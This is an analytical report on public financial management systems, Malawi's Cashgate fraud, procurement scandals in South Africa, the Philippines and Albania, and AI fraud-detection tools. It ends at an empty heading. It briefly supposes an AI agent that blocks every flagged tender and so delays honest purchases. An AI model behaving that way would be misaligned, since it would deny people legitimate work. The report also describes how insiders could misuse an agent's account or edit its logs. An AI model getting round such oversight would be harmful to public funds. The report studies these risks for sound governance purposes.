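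A treasury testing an agent should measure the share of spending it processes correctly as well as the share of vouchers, because an agent that processed 90 per cent of vouchers perfectly might have handled less than 15 per cent of the spending.

### Six countries

Studies of single countries offer only limited evidence on why some governments did better than others. Combaz (2015), in *Implementing integrated financial management information systems*, searched for research on low-income countries and found little that met even the basic standards of stating a method and making arguments that clearly followed from the evidence. A small group of researchers and donors had produced most of it, and they often cited one another. She called the findings overall "indicative rather than conclusive".

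Ethiopia is the best-known success. Stephen Peterson, whose papers Combaz summarises, credits gradual improvement of the procedures the government already had. Staff cleared backlogs and simplified the existing system before the reformers introduced software, which they built around users' requests and upgraded in small steps. They rejected a standard commercial package because it would have overwhelmed the staff. Senior officials did little more than secure money at critical moments, and Peterson thinks the project's obscurity protected it from interference. He reports that the reformers delivered the software on budget and ahead of schedule. However, Combaz's account relies on Peterson alone, and one case is not enough to tell whether the method or the people who applied it produced the success.

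Tanzania also went step by step, starting with the accountant general's department and ten ministries, but it had strong political backing and bought mid-range commercial software that a local firm supported. Two IMF experts, Jack Diamond and Pokar Khemani, judged it in 2005 the most successful IFMIS in English-speaking Africa. Two decades later, Stewart and colleagues list Tanzania among governments that have suffered from inflexible software. The government had not adapted the system's commitment controls, which contributed to a build-up of unpaid bills. The verdict on a system can therefore depend on when it is evaluated. Dr Stanforth, who studied ten years of Sri Lanka's IFMIS with Heeks, told Capacity4dev, a European Commission website, that "there's no snapshot of success, or of failure".

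Ghana tried to use software to drive large changes in financial procedures across government, but according to Combaz the changes did not happen. This was partly because consultants depended on donors for contracts, while donors depended on the consultants to spread good practice, much of which did not suit a public office. The World Bank later wrote that this first system, the Budget and Public Expenditure Management System, had failed to improve financial management.

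Its replacement, GIFMIS, is the system that scored 34 for functions and 9 for coverage. A further project aimed to complete it and extend its coverage, according to Ghana's Controller and Accountant-General's Department. The World Bank's *Ghana* (2022) rates that project's outcome satisfactory, and its lessons include the need for a careful integration plan wherever a government runs many IT systems. The rating means that the project largely met its agreed goals, but it does not establish how much of Ghana's spending now passes through the system.

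Uganda's pilot exposed many problems in both the software and treasury procedures. Rebuilding the system was expensive, and the government launched it with the defects while older systems kept running beside it. Combaz found two opposite assessments, both from 2009. Bwoch and Muwanga reported better speed, accuracy and control, while Kasumba judged the system a failure. Both may be right. Bwoch and Muwanga wrote in a book of insider accounts of Uganda's economic reforms, while Kasumba studied the system in local governments, where staffing and equipment problems were probably worse.

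Pakistan built its system through the Project to Improve Financial Reporting and Auditing (PIFRA). By 2016 it ran on good technology, but much of the state, including defence and the railways, did not use it to control spending before payment. The finance ministry told the central bank to pay billions of dollars in debt service and subsidies, such as those to the power sector, without first passing the payments through the system. Finance managers repeatedly complained that they had to add figures from manual records to get a full picture of the country's spending.

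In 2016, Cambodia's software had nearly the same functions as Pakistan's but scored lower on coverage, with 10 points to Pakistan's 15. Cambodia also scored lower on its treasury single account, so more of the government's cash was outside the treasury's control. Both governments may have extended their systems since then, so a ministry considering an agent would need current scores.

### What an agent would get wrong

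None of these evaluations concerns AI, and few compare a government that installed a system with a similar one that did not. They document faults better than they measure benefits, and the same faults recur across countries. An experienced clerk learns which parts of the ledger to distrust, but an AI agent could identify them only if someone pointed them out or if it could check the ledger against another record.

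Off-system spending probably matters most. In Ghana, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia, Hashim and Piatti found ministries holding advances in commercial bank accounts outside the treasury's control. Road funds, agency fees and donor money were often outside its control too. An agent asked how much cash the government had would count only the treasury's accounts. It might then recommend issuing treasury bills, which the commercial banks could buy with the ministries' deposits, so the government would pay interest on its own money.

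An agent might also treat a missing record as proof that nothing happened. If the health ministry's refrigerators had already been paid for from a donor account, the treasury's ledger would still show the invoice as unpaid, and an agent authorized to make payments would pay it again.

Some spending appears in the ledger without any detail. Many treasuries transfer a lump sum to a ministry's bank account, and the ministry then pays its suppliers outside the system. If the health ministry is funded this way, the ledger shows only one properly budgeted payment to the ministry. An agent searching the ledger for duplicate invoices or unknown suppliers would find none and might report no problems for the month.

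When payments are entered in the ledger late, an agent overestimates how much of the budget is left. Some governments pay first and post the entry afterwards, which Hashim and Piatti say creates only "the illusion of comprehensiveness". Suppose a budget line of 100 million shows 60 million spent, but the finance ministry has also told the central bank to pay 25 million directly, which a clerk will enter at the end of the month. The agent reports that 40 million is left when only 15 million is. If it approves a voucher for 30 million, the line is overspent by 15 million, although the agent followed the rules. Contracts that nobody records as commitments have the same effect, except that the shortfall appears later as unpaid bills. An agent that learned from past entries might also treat posting after payment as normal.

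Paper books kept alongside the software give the agent two versions of the facts. If an officer cancels a voucher in the paper register and nobody updates the software, the agent sees an open bill and prepares the payment. Telling it to trust the paper would cause the opposite error wherever clerks had stopped updating the register. Somebody would have to write down which record is final for each kind of transaction, because in many offices staff know this without having it in writing.

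Dependence on contractors makes errors harder to trace. Stewart and colleagues describe governments that are unsure who owns the software's code, or whose staff do not understand how the system works. The IMF's *Rethinking the Design of FMISs* (2019) adds that the long-term maintenance contracts vendors negotiate do not always fit a country's needs. In Rwanda, teams of consultants who barely coordinated produced a chart of accounts, the list of codes for classifying spending, that did not match the software. An agent coding invoices from that chart would have filed spending under the wrong headings. The same could happen later if a contractor's update changed the meaning of a field and the agent kept reading it the old way. The agent would probably come from another supplier, and the ministry might not be able to tell which supplier was at fault.

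Trained staff often leave because private firms pay better. Uganda struggled with high turnover among the people who maintained its system, and Rwanda lost local engineers. Departing staff take unwritten knowledge with them. For example, clerks may put payments they cannot identify under a temporary code and sort them out every quarter. Once those clerks have gone, an agent could mistake the code for a real programme and report that its spending was growing, with no one left who would notice the error.

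Power cuts affect both records and payments. Malawi's design called for 50 servers, including one in every ministry, and in countries with unreliable electricity each site also needs a backup supply. When a district office is offline for three weeks, its spending is missing from the central ledger, and an agent might report that the district is underspending and suggest moving its budget elsewhere. If the connection fails after the agent has instructed the bank but before the bank confirms the payment, the agent may send the instruction again. A unique number on every payment would prevent the bank from paying twice, provided it rejects repeated numbers.

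Bill Dorotinsky, who worked on the World Bank's 2011 study, warned that an IFMIS can also create new opportunities for corruption, because in practice only a few specialists control the data on budgets, accounts, cash and debt, and often on payroll and procurement as well. An agent would check a voucher against the purchase order and the vendor master file. An administrator who can edit all three could make them match, and the voucher would pass the check. In Malawi's Cashgate thefts, officials used this kind of access to delete payments from the IFMIS.

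*Overview of the progress of FMIS implementation* (Dener, 2011) recommends restricting access to the database and source code, keeping an audit trail and allowing changes to financial data only as recorded corrections. An administrator who can edit the audit trail can get around these measures, and could also edit the log of the agent's actions if it is on the same server. The agent could detect a deleted payment only by comparing the ledger with a record the administrator cannot edit, such as the central bank's statement.

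## Forensic audits of payment fraud

In Malawi's 2013 "Cashgate" scandal, officials and businesspeople used the government's financial management system, IFMIS, to pay firms that had supplied nothing, and someone then deleted many of the payments from the system. Britain's aid department paid for forensic accountants, who traced individual cheques from the ledger to the bank counter. Baker Tilly's *Report on Fraud and Mismanagement of Malawi Government Finances* (2014) presents their first findings, which cover April to September 2013, and describes step by step how insiders got past the treasury's controls.

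### How the money got out

Malawi's IFMIS ran on Epicor, a commercial accounting package that the contractor Soft-Tech began installing in 2005. Ministries entered payment vouchers in it and sent the paper vouchers by hand, without the supporting documents, to the Accountant General's Department, which keeps the government's accounts. The department printed the cheques, its officers signed them, and the Reserve Bank of Malawi, the central bank, paid them.

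The IFMIS paid registered suppliers, so the thieves needed firms. Osward Lutepo, a businessman who pleaded guilty to conspiracy and money laundering, provided two. *The Republic versus Osward Lutepo* sets out facts that he accepted in full. Politicians and civil servants had recruited IT staff who knew how to compromise the IFMIS, and then businesspeople who could receive the cheques. Lutepo was waiting for late payments on genuine contracts with the Malawi Defence Force, and he said the organisers led him to believe that cooperating would speed them up. His firms received 4.2 billion Malawi kwacha (MK) for goods and services they never delivered. He handed over most of it in cash and kept at least MK 400 million. He named politicians as the main beneficiaries, but the judge, Kapindu, stressed that they were not before the court and that only a trial could prove their part.

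The false vouchers used ordinary budget headings, such as building maintenance and road repair. Of the first MK 6.1 billion that Baker Tilly traced, 61 per cent came from the budget of the tourism, wildlife and culture ministry and 35 per cent from the budget of the president's office. The department often issued the cheques in numerical sequence. On 26 August 2013, three consecutive cheques worth just over MK 1 billion went to one of Lutepo's firms.

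Many of the receiving accounts had been dormant or were only two or three months old. One company registered in May, opened its account in June and received MK 517 million from the government in August. Recipients then withdrew the money quickly. Lutepo's firm withdrew MK 1.27 billion from 2 to 5 September, equal to more than 1.4 per cent of all the kwacha in circulation.

Someone then deleted records from the database. Soft-Tech found 598 lines missing, all under the user IDs of four people. Each payment creates several lines of debits and credits, so these amounted to 151 transactions. Of the missing lines, 259 were deleted between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The lines seem to have been deleted in blocks, because a few small and probably genuine payments disappeared along with the large ones next to them.

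Deleting a payment also makes a budget line appear to have more money left than it does, which may have been one reason for the deletions. The accountant general's staff first noticed irregularities during a routine check of the Budget Exception Report, according to the UK government's *Audit report on fraud and mismanagement in Malawi* (2014).

### Passwords, signatures and banks

Baker Tilly judged Malawi's written rules adequate but found that officials did not apply them. Staff commonly shared passwords or got hold of each other's, so the auditors could not tell whether the owners of the four user IDs had made the deletions themselves. An IT administrator had given those IDs administrator rights, which allowed users to process any transaction and access the underlying database. Nobody closed the accounts of staff who had left or moved to another ministry. The thieves already had access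 to the IFMIS, which Baker Tilly tried twice to break into from outside without success.

Baker Tilly blamed users for the deletions and found no fault in the IFMIS. That is only partly convincing, because the firm also found that the software had no menu report of changes to the vendor master file and that some users' access rights combined duties that should have been separate. Stricter settings would have made the theft harder, even with the same staff.

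Large cheques needed three signatures. The assistant accountant general told the auditors, Baker Tilly, that two other officers had already reviewed each payment, so a further check was unnecessary. In the auditors' sample, this officer had signed 240 cheques worth MK 40 billion, including 28 whose ledger entries were later deleted. If earlier signatories also relied on someone else's check, three signatures gave no more protection than one. Baker Tilly also reported that junior staff could not challenge some senior staff. It did not establish which signatories took part in the theft and which were careless.

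Basic checks on the number of signatures also failed. Among the 352 transactions the auditors examined closely, 18 cheques, each worth between MK 13 million and MK 209 million, had only two signatures, and the central bank paid them all. The bank told the auditors that it honoured every cheque the system printed, whether or not the funds were available. However, it had agreed with the government that they would work together to stop fraudulent cheques.

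The accountant general's staff had not reconciled the bank accounts since April 2012. Even qualified accountants believed that they could do reconciliations only in the IFMIS, and attempts to automate the work had stalled because the opening balances did not match. Ministries could not reconcile their own payments either, because they received no bank statements. Internal auditors in some ministries checked vouchers before payment when they should have been testing the controls, and the auditor general had not reported the missing reconciliations.

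Commercial banks could also have stopped the money. National Audit Office Malawi's *Report on Fraud and Mismanagement of Malawi Government Finances* (September 2014), Baker Tilly's second report, describes a firm that banked MK 106 million in August 2013 after never receiving more than MK 1 million in any month of the previous two years. Its bank filed no suspicious transaction report. The auditors knew of such reports on at least two of the 53 businesses whose files they had handed over. Banks also lost deposit slips and cheque images, so investigators could not tell who had received some of the cash.

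### What the auditors could count

Baker Tilly examined the government's 11 main bank accounts, which carried 368,526 transactions in the fifteen months to September 2013, but not 529 others. These add up to 540 accounts, although the audit report also gives a total of at least 554 at the central bank. The accountant general's list of accounts was out of date.

The auditors could not read every transaction even in the 11 accounts. They selected 501, made up of all payments above MK 90 million and repeated payments of the same value between MK 12.5 million and MK 90 million, and examined the deleted entries separately. Both methods would have missed a one-off false payment of MK 80 million if its entry had not been deleted.

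The February total was MK 13.7 billion. Of this, MK 6.1 billion went to 16 companies that had no evidence of supplying anything. Another MK 4 billion went to two newly formed companies without supporting documents, and the auditors classed MK 3.6 billion paid to the same two as the result of inflated prices. The second report revised the figures:

| Finding, in billions of kwacha | February 2014 | September 2014 |
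|---|---|---|
| Cashgate payments, ledger entry deleted | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Cashgate payments, ledger entry not deleted | not listed | 1.3 |
| Overpriced goods | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Other payments with no supply | not listed | 1.9 |
| Invoices paid more than once | not listed | 1.0 |
| An unauthorised purchase of buses | not listed | 0.5 |
| All losses | 9.7 | 15.5 |
| "At risk": documents missing or unclear | 4.0 | 8.8 |

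According to the second report, the loss rose from MK 13.7 billion to MK 15.5 billion, but only the first figure includes payments "at risk". Without those payments, the loss rose from MK 9.7 billion to MK 15.5 billion. Adding "at risk" payments to the MK 15.5 billion gives about MK 24 billion, the total that Malawian newspapers usually quote. That total combines money the auditors classed as lost with money for which they were still waiting for documents.

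A later audit by PricewaterhouseCoopers produced a far larger figure. It could not reconcile MK 577 billion of public money between 2009 and 2014, which another firm later cut to MK 236 billion, according to The Nation's *Mphwiyo, 18 others found with case to answer*. Neither figure measures theft, because unreconciled money may have been stolen, misposted or recorded without a document.

The search for deletions had gaps too. Soft-Tech investigated deletions from a system it had installed itself, and it covered only July to September 2013. When Baker Tilly restored old backups of several ministries' databases in 2014, it found 109 missing journal numbers in the records of the president's office, apparently from before that period. Baker Tilly could not tell without more work whether these were further deletions or harmless gaps. Forensic audits also begin only after someone has noticed a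 problem. If the accountant general's staff had skipped their routine check that September, there would have been no audit, so the recorded cases may over-represent thieves who took large sums or hid their thefts badly.

### Convictions and recoveries

Anders (2021) found in *Law Enforcement and High-Level Corruption in Malawi* that by 2019 the courts had concluded 13 of about 60 Cashgate cases, and about 40 had not reached trial. Most of those convicted were businesspeople whose firms had passed the money on. The state recovered far less than it had lost. Anders also found that the security and auditing of the IFMIS still had considerable weaknesses.

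Lutepo gave up company assets worth MK 370 million, slightly less than the MK 400 million he admitted keeping and under a tenth of what went through his accounts. Anders lists two senior civil servants who received long prison sentences. One of them, Leonard Karonga, pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiracy and money laundering, including a payment of MK 520 million for six buses. According to Mwale, in *The Republic v Leonard Karonga*, Karonga was the first defendant in a high-profile Malawian case to testify for the state before his own sentencing, which did not take place until March 2018.

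The largest trial, of a former budget director and 18 others, went more slowly. In 2023, when a judgment was due, the Supreme Court of Appeal refused to halt it, allAfrica reported. The former budget director absconded. The state took the house he had put up as bail security, worth just under 400,000 dollars, and in December 2024 the Supreme Court of Appeal dismissed an appeal against the forfeiture, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *Malawi recovers Cashgate property using non-conviction based forfeiture*. The Institute puts the total alleged embezzlement at around 25 million dollars.

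### Kenya, Uganda and Bangladesh

Four other thefts are widely known in outline, but not in the cheque-by-cheque detail of the Malawian audits, so they are weaker evidence about particular controls.

In Kenya, a small group of linked firms received about 791 million shillings from the National Youth Service, a government training scheme, in payments that became a public scandal in 2015. An officer whose IFMIS account had approved transactions said others had used his password. As in Malawi, the system's records could identify the account but not the person using it.

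In 2012, Uganda's auditor general reported that officials had diverted about 50 billion shillings intended for the recovery of the war-damaged north, much of it donor money. The money moved through the Office of the Prime Minister, but the treasury and the central bank also had to act to release it. A court convicted the office's principal accountant the following year in a case that involved forged signatures, and the government repaid several donors.

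In the Ugandan theft that came to light in 2024, about 60 billion shillings due to international lenders went to company accounts abroad instead. Early reports blamed hackers, but prosecutors later charged finance ministry officials. The charges are not convictions, but the change of suspects shows how easily a theft by insiders can look like an outside attack.

In February 2016, intruders entered the network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. They used its credentials on SWIFT, the interbank messaging system, to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment orders worth about $951 million. Five orders went through. One sent $20 million to Sri Lanka, where the money was stopped after a bank on the route queried a misspelt name. The other four sent $81 million to accounts in the Philippines that had been opened with false identities months before. Malicious software hid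 the transfers from staff in Dhaka. A Philippine court convicted a bank branch manager of money laundering in 2019. Bangladesh recovered about $15 million of the $81 million in the first years.

In Malawi and Bangladesh, and according to the officer in Kenya too, unauthorized people sent the payment instructions from valid accounts. A system that checks only whether an account has the right to approve a payment will accept such an instruction. Duties were formally separate in Malawi and Uganda, but the people holding them worked together or signed without checking. Someone later altered the records in Malawi, and the intruders in Bangladesh hid the records of their orders. Malawi's central bank paid every instruction, while most of the Bangladeshi orders failed because someone at another institution asked a question.

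### Cashgate with an AI agent in the treasury

Malawi's treasury used no AI agents in 2013, so any account of what one would have done there is inferred from the audits. But the audits record the order of events in enough detail to show where an agent could have helped and where the thieves could have used it.

An agent with read-only access could have matched the bank statements to the ledger every day, which nobody had done since April 2012. The 11 main accounts carried about 1,100 transactions each working day. If one in fifty failed to match because of a bounced cheque, a reversal or a miscoded voucher, staff would have had about 22 cases a day to investigate. A simple program can do the matching, but an agent might also look for missing vouchers, ask the ministry about them and rank the unresolved cases.

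Matching has to continue after the day of payment. When a false cheque cleared, its entry was often still in the ledger, so the bank record and the ledger agreed. The mismatch appeared only when someone deleted the entry, and by then much of the cash could be gone. The agent would have needed to recheck old payments and keep its own copy of each day's ledger where the IFMIS administrators could not reach it.

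With a daily copy of the ledger, an agent might have found the fraud in August. On 27 August someone deleted the entry for a cheque of MK 396 million to Lutepo's second firm. The cheque never reached the bank, so a bank reconciliation would have missed the deletion, but a comparison with the previous day's ledger would have revealed it. Lutepo's first firm made its largest withdrawals from 2 September. An honest investigator who received the alert on 28 August and persuaded a bank to freeze the accounts could have saved more than MK 1 billion. Malawi's Anti-Corruption Bureau later froze MK 150 million left in another company's account.

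The alert could also have led to no action. Another cheque for almost the same amount went to the same firm, so a colluding officer could have explained the deletion as the correction of a mistake. If the alerts went only to the Accountant General's Department, someone with an administrator's password could have marked them as resolved. Sending them to the auditor general as well would have been safer, although that office had not noticed the lack of reconciliations.

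The bank's records also had problems. Statements that central bank staff extracted without supervision differed slightly from those extracted under supervision, and the closing balances on two months' electronic statements for one account appeared to be wrong by a total of MK 1.1 billion. An agent would have needed to get its data directly from the central bank's system. Even with perfect data, matching bank records to the ledger would have missed the 32 cheques, worth MK 1.3 billion, that stayed in the ledger. To catch those, the agent would have had to notice that the payees were unlikely suppliers or that no delivery note existed.

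An AI agent drafting payment vouchers could have refused to prepare one without a purchase order, an invoice and a goods received note, which Malawi's treasury rules already required. Most Cashgate payments had no such papers, so this check would have blocked them at first. The conspirators would probably then have forged the documents. They had people in the ministries and firms willing to receive the money, and the agent would have seen only the papers. Still, forgery would have required more work and more accomplices, and left more evidence for investigators. Thieves could also have bypassed the agent, because staff already added vouchers to the list of payments after the IFMIS had generated it.

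An AI agent with authority to approve payments might have done better than the signatories. It would have had no career to protect and no pressure to finish signing cheques by the end of the day, and it could have opened the file for each of the 240 payments that the assistant accountant general signed. But its designers would have had to stop it from treating earlier approvals as evidence that a payment was genuine, because that reasoning had made the third signature meaningless.

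The agent would also have needed a user account, and in this office staff shared passwords and an administrator handed out full rights. Someone with those rights could have approved payments in the agent's name, raised its limits or told it to trust certain suppliers. The log would then have shown an approval by the agent, and nobody would have had to forge a signature or bribe a signatory. Malawi's treasury rules make an officer who authorises a wrong payment personally liable, though the auditors knew of no case where this was enforced. An agent cannot be held liable. Prosecutors would have had fewer potential witnesses, because the cases against Cashgate's organisers relied partly on participants such as Karonga, who later testified.

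Baker Tilly found 22 uncashed cheques, worth MK 1.2 billion, whose entries someone had deleted. The auditors suspected that some of the holders had heard about the investigation and stayed away from the bank. An agent sending electronic transfers under stolen credentials would have delivered the money at once, without the delay that saved it. The intruders in Bangladesh sent their 35 orders in one night, and checks at banks whose systems they did not control limited the loss. A treasury that let an agent execute payments would need a similar check outside its own IFMIS. For example, the central bank could hold large first payments to new accounts until an officer had phoned the ministry that ordered the goods.

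## Procurement fraud and the AI tools used against it

Most Cashgate payments had no supporting papers. Procurement fraud is harder to detect because it usually comes with a complete file. The quotations, invoice and delivery note match because the people stealing the money wrote them or paid someone to sign them. Recent investigations in South Africa and the Philippines describe how this works in enough detail to judge which parts an AI system could have caught.

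### Tembisa Hospital: three quotes from one syndicate

Tembisa is a public hospital in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg. In September 2025, South Africa's Special Investigating Unit, a state anti-corruption body, released interim findings on the hospital. The unit was examining 4,501 purchase orders to 207 suppliers, worth R2.04 billion. It blamed three syndicates for looting more than R2 billion, though the orders it linked to them total about R1.7 billion. Smaller groups and suppliers not linked to any group account for the rest.

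Officials at Tembisa Hospital could avoid an open tender by keeping a purchase below R500,000 and collecting three quotes, so they split purchases into orders just under that limit, and the syndicates supplied the competing quotes. Investigators found winning and losing bidders with the same directors or family ties, and traced R1.1 million that winners had paid to losing bidders. *Syndicates bypassed database to loot R2bn at Tembisa Hospital* (Moyo, 2025) reports that hospital staff also approached firms outside the national supplier database, which they were supposed to use.

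Later checks failed too. At the provincial health department, the people who certified that a bidder complied with the rules also approved the purchase orders. At the hospital, clerks recorded goods as received before the supervisor had signed for them, and that record released the payment.

The unit concluded that the hospital received no goods from these transactions, but its evidence is less conclusive. The unit also wrote that the delivery records suggested "many" goods might never have arrived, and it compared item prices as if some had.

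Babita Deokaran, a senior finance official in the province, noticed the pattern without any special software. She found that Tembisa accounted for 63 per cent of the province's purchase orders between R400,000 and R500,000 from April to July 2021, although Gauteng has larger hospitals. She reported this on 4 August, and gunmen killed her later that month. The province published an investigation in December 2022. The hospital's spending on medical supplies then fell from R948 million in one financial year to R255 million in the next, while patient numbers rose. The timing suggests that exposure stopped much of the fraud, though some suppliers may have moved to other hospitals.

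The investigation should finish in November 2027. The unit has linked R122 million in corrupt payments to officials and identified at least 15 of them, from clerks to managers. Prosecutors charged a businessman, Stefan Govindraju, in September 2026. They allege that he secretly owned many of the supplier companies, caused losses of over R583 million and paid officials more than R41 million, according to SAnews' *Tembisa Hospital graft* (2026). eNCA's *Tembisa Hospital's R600m syndicate 'Kingpin' in court* (2026) reports 70 charges. A tribunal has frozen R42.4 million in assets and restricted the dealings of a man who sat on the committee that judged the quotations, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Two nurses accused of taking millions from Govindraju's alleged syndicate got bail in November, according to Selane's *Two Tembisa Hospital accused granted R30k bail each in alleged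 R635m corruption* (2026). The courts have yet to test these allegations.

### Philippine flood walls that auditors could not find

In August 2025 the Philippine Commission on Audit ordered a fraud audit of flood-control projects in Bulacan, a province north of Manila (Argosino, *COA orders fraud audit into flood control projects in Bulacan*, 2025). By October its auditors had reported on four fully paid "ghost" projects worth 351 million pesos (Manila Bulletin, *COA turns over to ICI 4 fraud audit reports*, 2025).

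*COA flags P325-M Bulacan flood projects over alleged anomalies* (Argosino, 2026) reports audit findings on four more riverbank walls. In Hagonoy, the public works department had declared a wall complete, but the auditors found nothing at the approved site. The wall that officials pointed to stood about 694 metres away. In Malolos, the wall the department identified had existed for almost a year before the contract began. In Calumpit, the wall's location and measurements did not match the contract, and it bore markings from a different contract. In Guiguinto, the contractor seemed to have built somewhere else without permission.

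*One Year After the Flood-Control Speech* (Latoza, 2026) summarises testimony to congressional inquiries that the theft started long before any contractor bid. Witnesses said that legislators and officials inserted projects in the national budget in return for a share of the money. They said district engineers collected this money from contractors, kept a little, and delivered the rest in suitcases to the legislators' aides, often in hotel car parks. *Alcantara's ex-aide confirms flood cash deliveries* (Ong, 2026) reports that one engineer's former assistant has confirmed carrying billions of pesos this way.

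Estimates of the total loss vary widely. A senator who led one inquiry estimated that 180 billion pesos had been diverted to ghost projects since 2016. Greenpeace estimated losses of up to 1 trillion pesos from 2023 to 2025, but its figure covers all projects labelled as climate measures. Neither figure comes from an audit, and the batches of projects that auditors inspected in Bulacan were worth a few hundred million pesos each.

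By July 2026, Latoza had counted at least 45 people facing charges: 33 former public works officials, eight contractors and four current or former members of Congress. The former public works secretary appeared in the anti-graft court in September over an alleged kickback scheme (Mendoza, 2026, *Bonoan faces arraignment in remaining flood control graft case*). On 3 December, Orcullo (2026) reported in *Rep. Edwin Gardiola Faces Malversation Charges Over P186M Flood Control Contracts* that another congressman faced malversation charges over contracts worth 186 million pesos.

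### What the files could reveal

Some clues in these cases were in the government's own data. Others existed only in a bank's records or on a riverbank.

| Clue | Case | Where an investigator could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders bunched just under R500,000 | Tembisa | List of purchase orders |
| Winner and losers with the same directors | Tembisa | Quotations compared with the company register |
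| Winners paying losers | Tembisa | Bank records |
| Goods entered as received before anyone signed | Tembisa | Payment system compared with the paper receipt |
| Two different walls, both priced at 77.19 million pesos | Flood control | List of contracts |
| No construction plans or cost breakdowns | Flood control | Payment file |
| Wall older than its contract | Flood control | Old satellite images |
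| No wall at the approved site | Flood control | Site visit, drone or recent satellite image |
| Markings from another contract | Flood control | Site visit |

Satellite images let auditors check some work without visiting the site. The Philippine auditors used them along with drones and geotagged photographs, and software could compare images of every approved site before and after construction. This would show whether a river wall was built, but not whether it contains enough steel or whether bandages were delivered. Someone still has to dig into the concrete or count the boxes to check those.

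### How red-flag tools work

Red-flag software does what Deokaran did, but for every purchase, every day. A tender that attracts only one bid may have had a specification that excluded everyone else. Several orders to one supplier within a few days, each slightly below a threshold, suggest that somebody split a larger purchase. Bidders that share an address, telephone number or director may be the same people. The software can also check for patterns over time, such as four firms that take turns winning, or a firm that bids forty times and always loses to the same rival.

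Each flag can have an innocent explanation. A remote district may have only one builder, and small firms in a provincial town often rent rooms in the same building. Suppose a country holds 10,000 tenders a year, of which 300 are rigged, and a tool flags 70 per cent of the rigged ones and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 210 rigged tenders and 485 honest ones, so about seven in ten flagged tenders would be honest. The list could still help an audit office with four investigators a great deal, since only about three in every hundred tenders picked at random would be rigged. But an agent that blocked every flagged tender would delay 485 honest purchases, including some purchases of medicine.

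Fraudsters also adapt to the flags they know about. A check for single bids would not have flagged any of Tembisa's orders, because every file contained three quotes. A check for shared directors would have flagged some of them, if the company register was accurate and the fraudsters had not used relatives or paid strangers as fronts.

The best-known tools come from outside Africa and Asia. One is Alice, which Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, credits to Brazil's comptroller general. It reads newly published federal tenders and alerts auditors to suspicious ones while officials can still correct or cancel them. Brazilian officials put the value of tenders suspended or cancelled after its alerts in the billions of reais, but that total does not measure money saved or fraud prevented. A ministry that corrects a faulty notice and buys the same goods a month later has saved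 far less than the value of the tender, and may never have intended any fraud.

Ukraine's Dozorro, run by the local branch of Transparency International, checks tenders on ProZorro, the state's electronic procurement platform. Its developers asked about 20 specialists to judge some 3,500 tenders and trained a model on the answers. In 2018 the organisation reported that the model had found 26 per cent more tenders with an unjustified winner than earlier selection methods, 37 per cent more with groundless disqualifications, and 298 per cent more with signs of collusion. The last figure means roughly four times as many, which could be a rise from five cases to twenty or from 500 to 2,000. Because the specialists' judgement was also the standard of success, the results show that the model was good at finding tenders that specialists considered suspicious, but not how many of those were corrupt.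 Dozorro also depends on the government publishing tenders in a form software can read, which many low-capacity states do not do.

A model trained on proven fraud has a similar limit, because it learns from the cases investigators chose to pursue. If South Africa trained one on the Tembisa files, it would learn that medical supplies bought in orders just below R500,000 are suspicious. It would treat every other hospital's orders as honest, including any that nobody had investigated. The model would not flag a syndicate that used orders of R300,000 or overcharged on a single large tender. Investigators would then examine the tenders it did flag, find fraud among them and add those cases to its training data, which would reinforce the bias. An audit office can counter this by investigating some unflagged tenders chosen at random. Most will be honest, so this is expensive, but it can reveal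 fraud the model misses.

### Albania's AI minister

With Alice and Dozorro, people still make the decision. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promised to go further in September 2025, when he presented an avatar called Diella as a cabinet minister. Diella was to assess each bid independently and help make tenders "100% free of corruption", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). Albania has a more developed digital administration than most of the states discussed here, but no other government has come closer to testing whether AI can remove corruption from procurement.

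Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's portal for public services, and was still a chatbot five months after its promotion to minister. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes an IT expert who had seen no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. The court case was brought by the actor whose face and voice the government had used for Diella. She said she had agreed only to their use for the portal assistant. Brojka, writing in May, understood that the agency behind Diella would buy a different AI system for tenders, and considered the prime minister's announcement close to public relations.

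In November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised procurement, as Kalemi (2026) reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Diella will take part at every stage, from checking bidders' documents to setting the price ceiling and evaluating offers, according to fax.al's *Diella futet në çdo hallkë të tenderëve*. A second assistant, Gjoni, will join it, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. These reports describe plans, and none names a contract Diella has awarded or a bidder it has rejected, so fourteen months after the announcement they still gave no result by which to judge it.

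Diella's legal position is also less novel than the title of minister suggests. The president's decree on the new government gave Rama direct responsibility for Diella, as Tirana Times reported, so a human holds the powers of the office. The avatar's speech to parliament included the claim that the constitution "doesn’t speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", according to Semini (2025), in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. That may answer the objection that a minister must be a person, but it does not establish who would be liable in court for a wrongly awarded contract. The procurement law has allowed officials to use AI since 2024, but Brojka found that the amendments permitting this do not specify how the state will monitor such a system or which institution is liable when it goes wrong.

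The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) runs Diella, Albania's AI minister, and manages the state's databases and IT purchases. Prosecutors have charged its director and deputy director with rigging tenders for a criminal group. In December 2025 a court ordered restrictions, including house arrest, on senior officials. The authorities have ordered the seizure of over 40 million euros in assets, but none of the accused had been indicted by August, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. One of two businessmen whom prosecutors place at the centre of the group was arrested on 26 August after months in hiding, according to Tirana Times (2026).

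If the allegations are true, even a perfectly honest AI judging the bids would have received an inflated budget and no complaints. The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*, a blog post on the investigation, describes the group inflating the value of a tender before bidding opened. It quotes one of the accused as saying, "The project is 2 million, we’ll make it 4." Prosecutors also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him so that he would drop appeals against AKSHI tenders. If Diella comes to set price ceilings, it could catch the inflation by comparing past prices, but only if the people under investigation, or their successors, do not control the price data it uses.

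### How an agent that evaluates bids can go wrong

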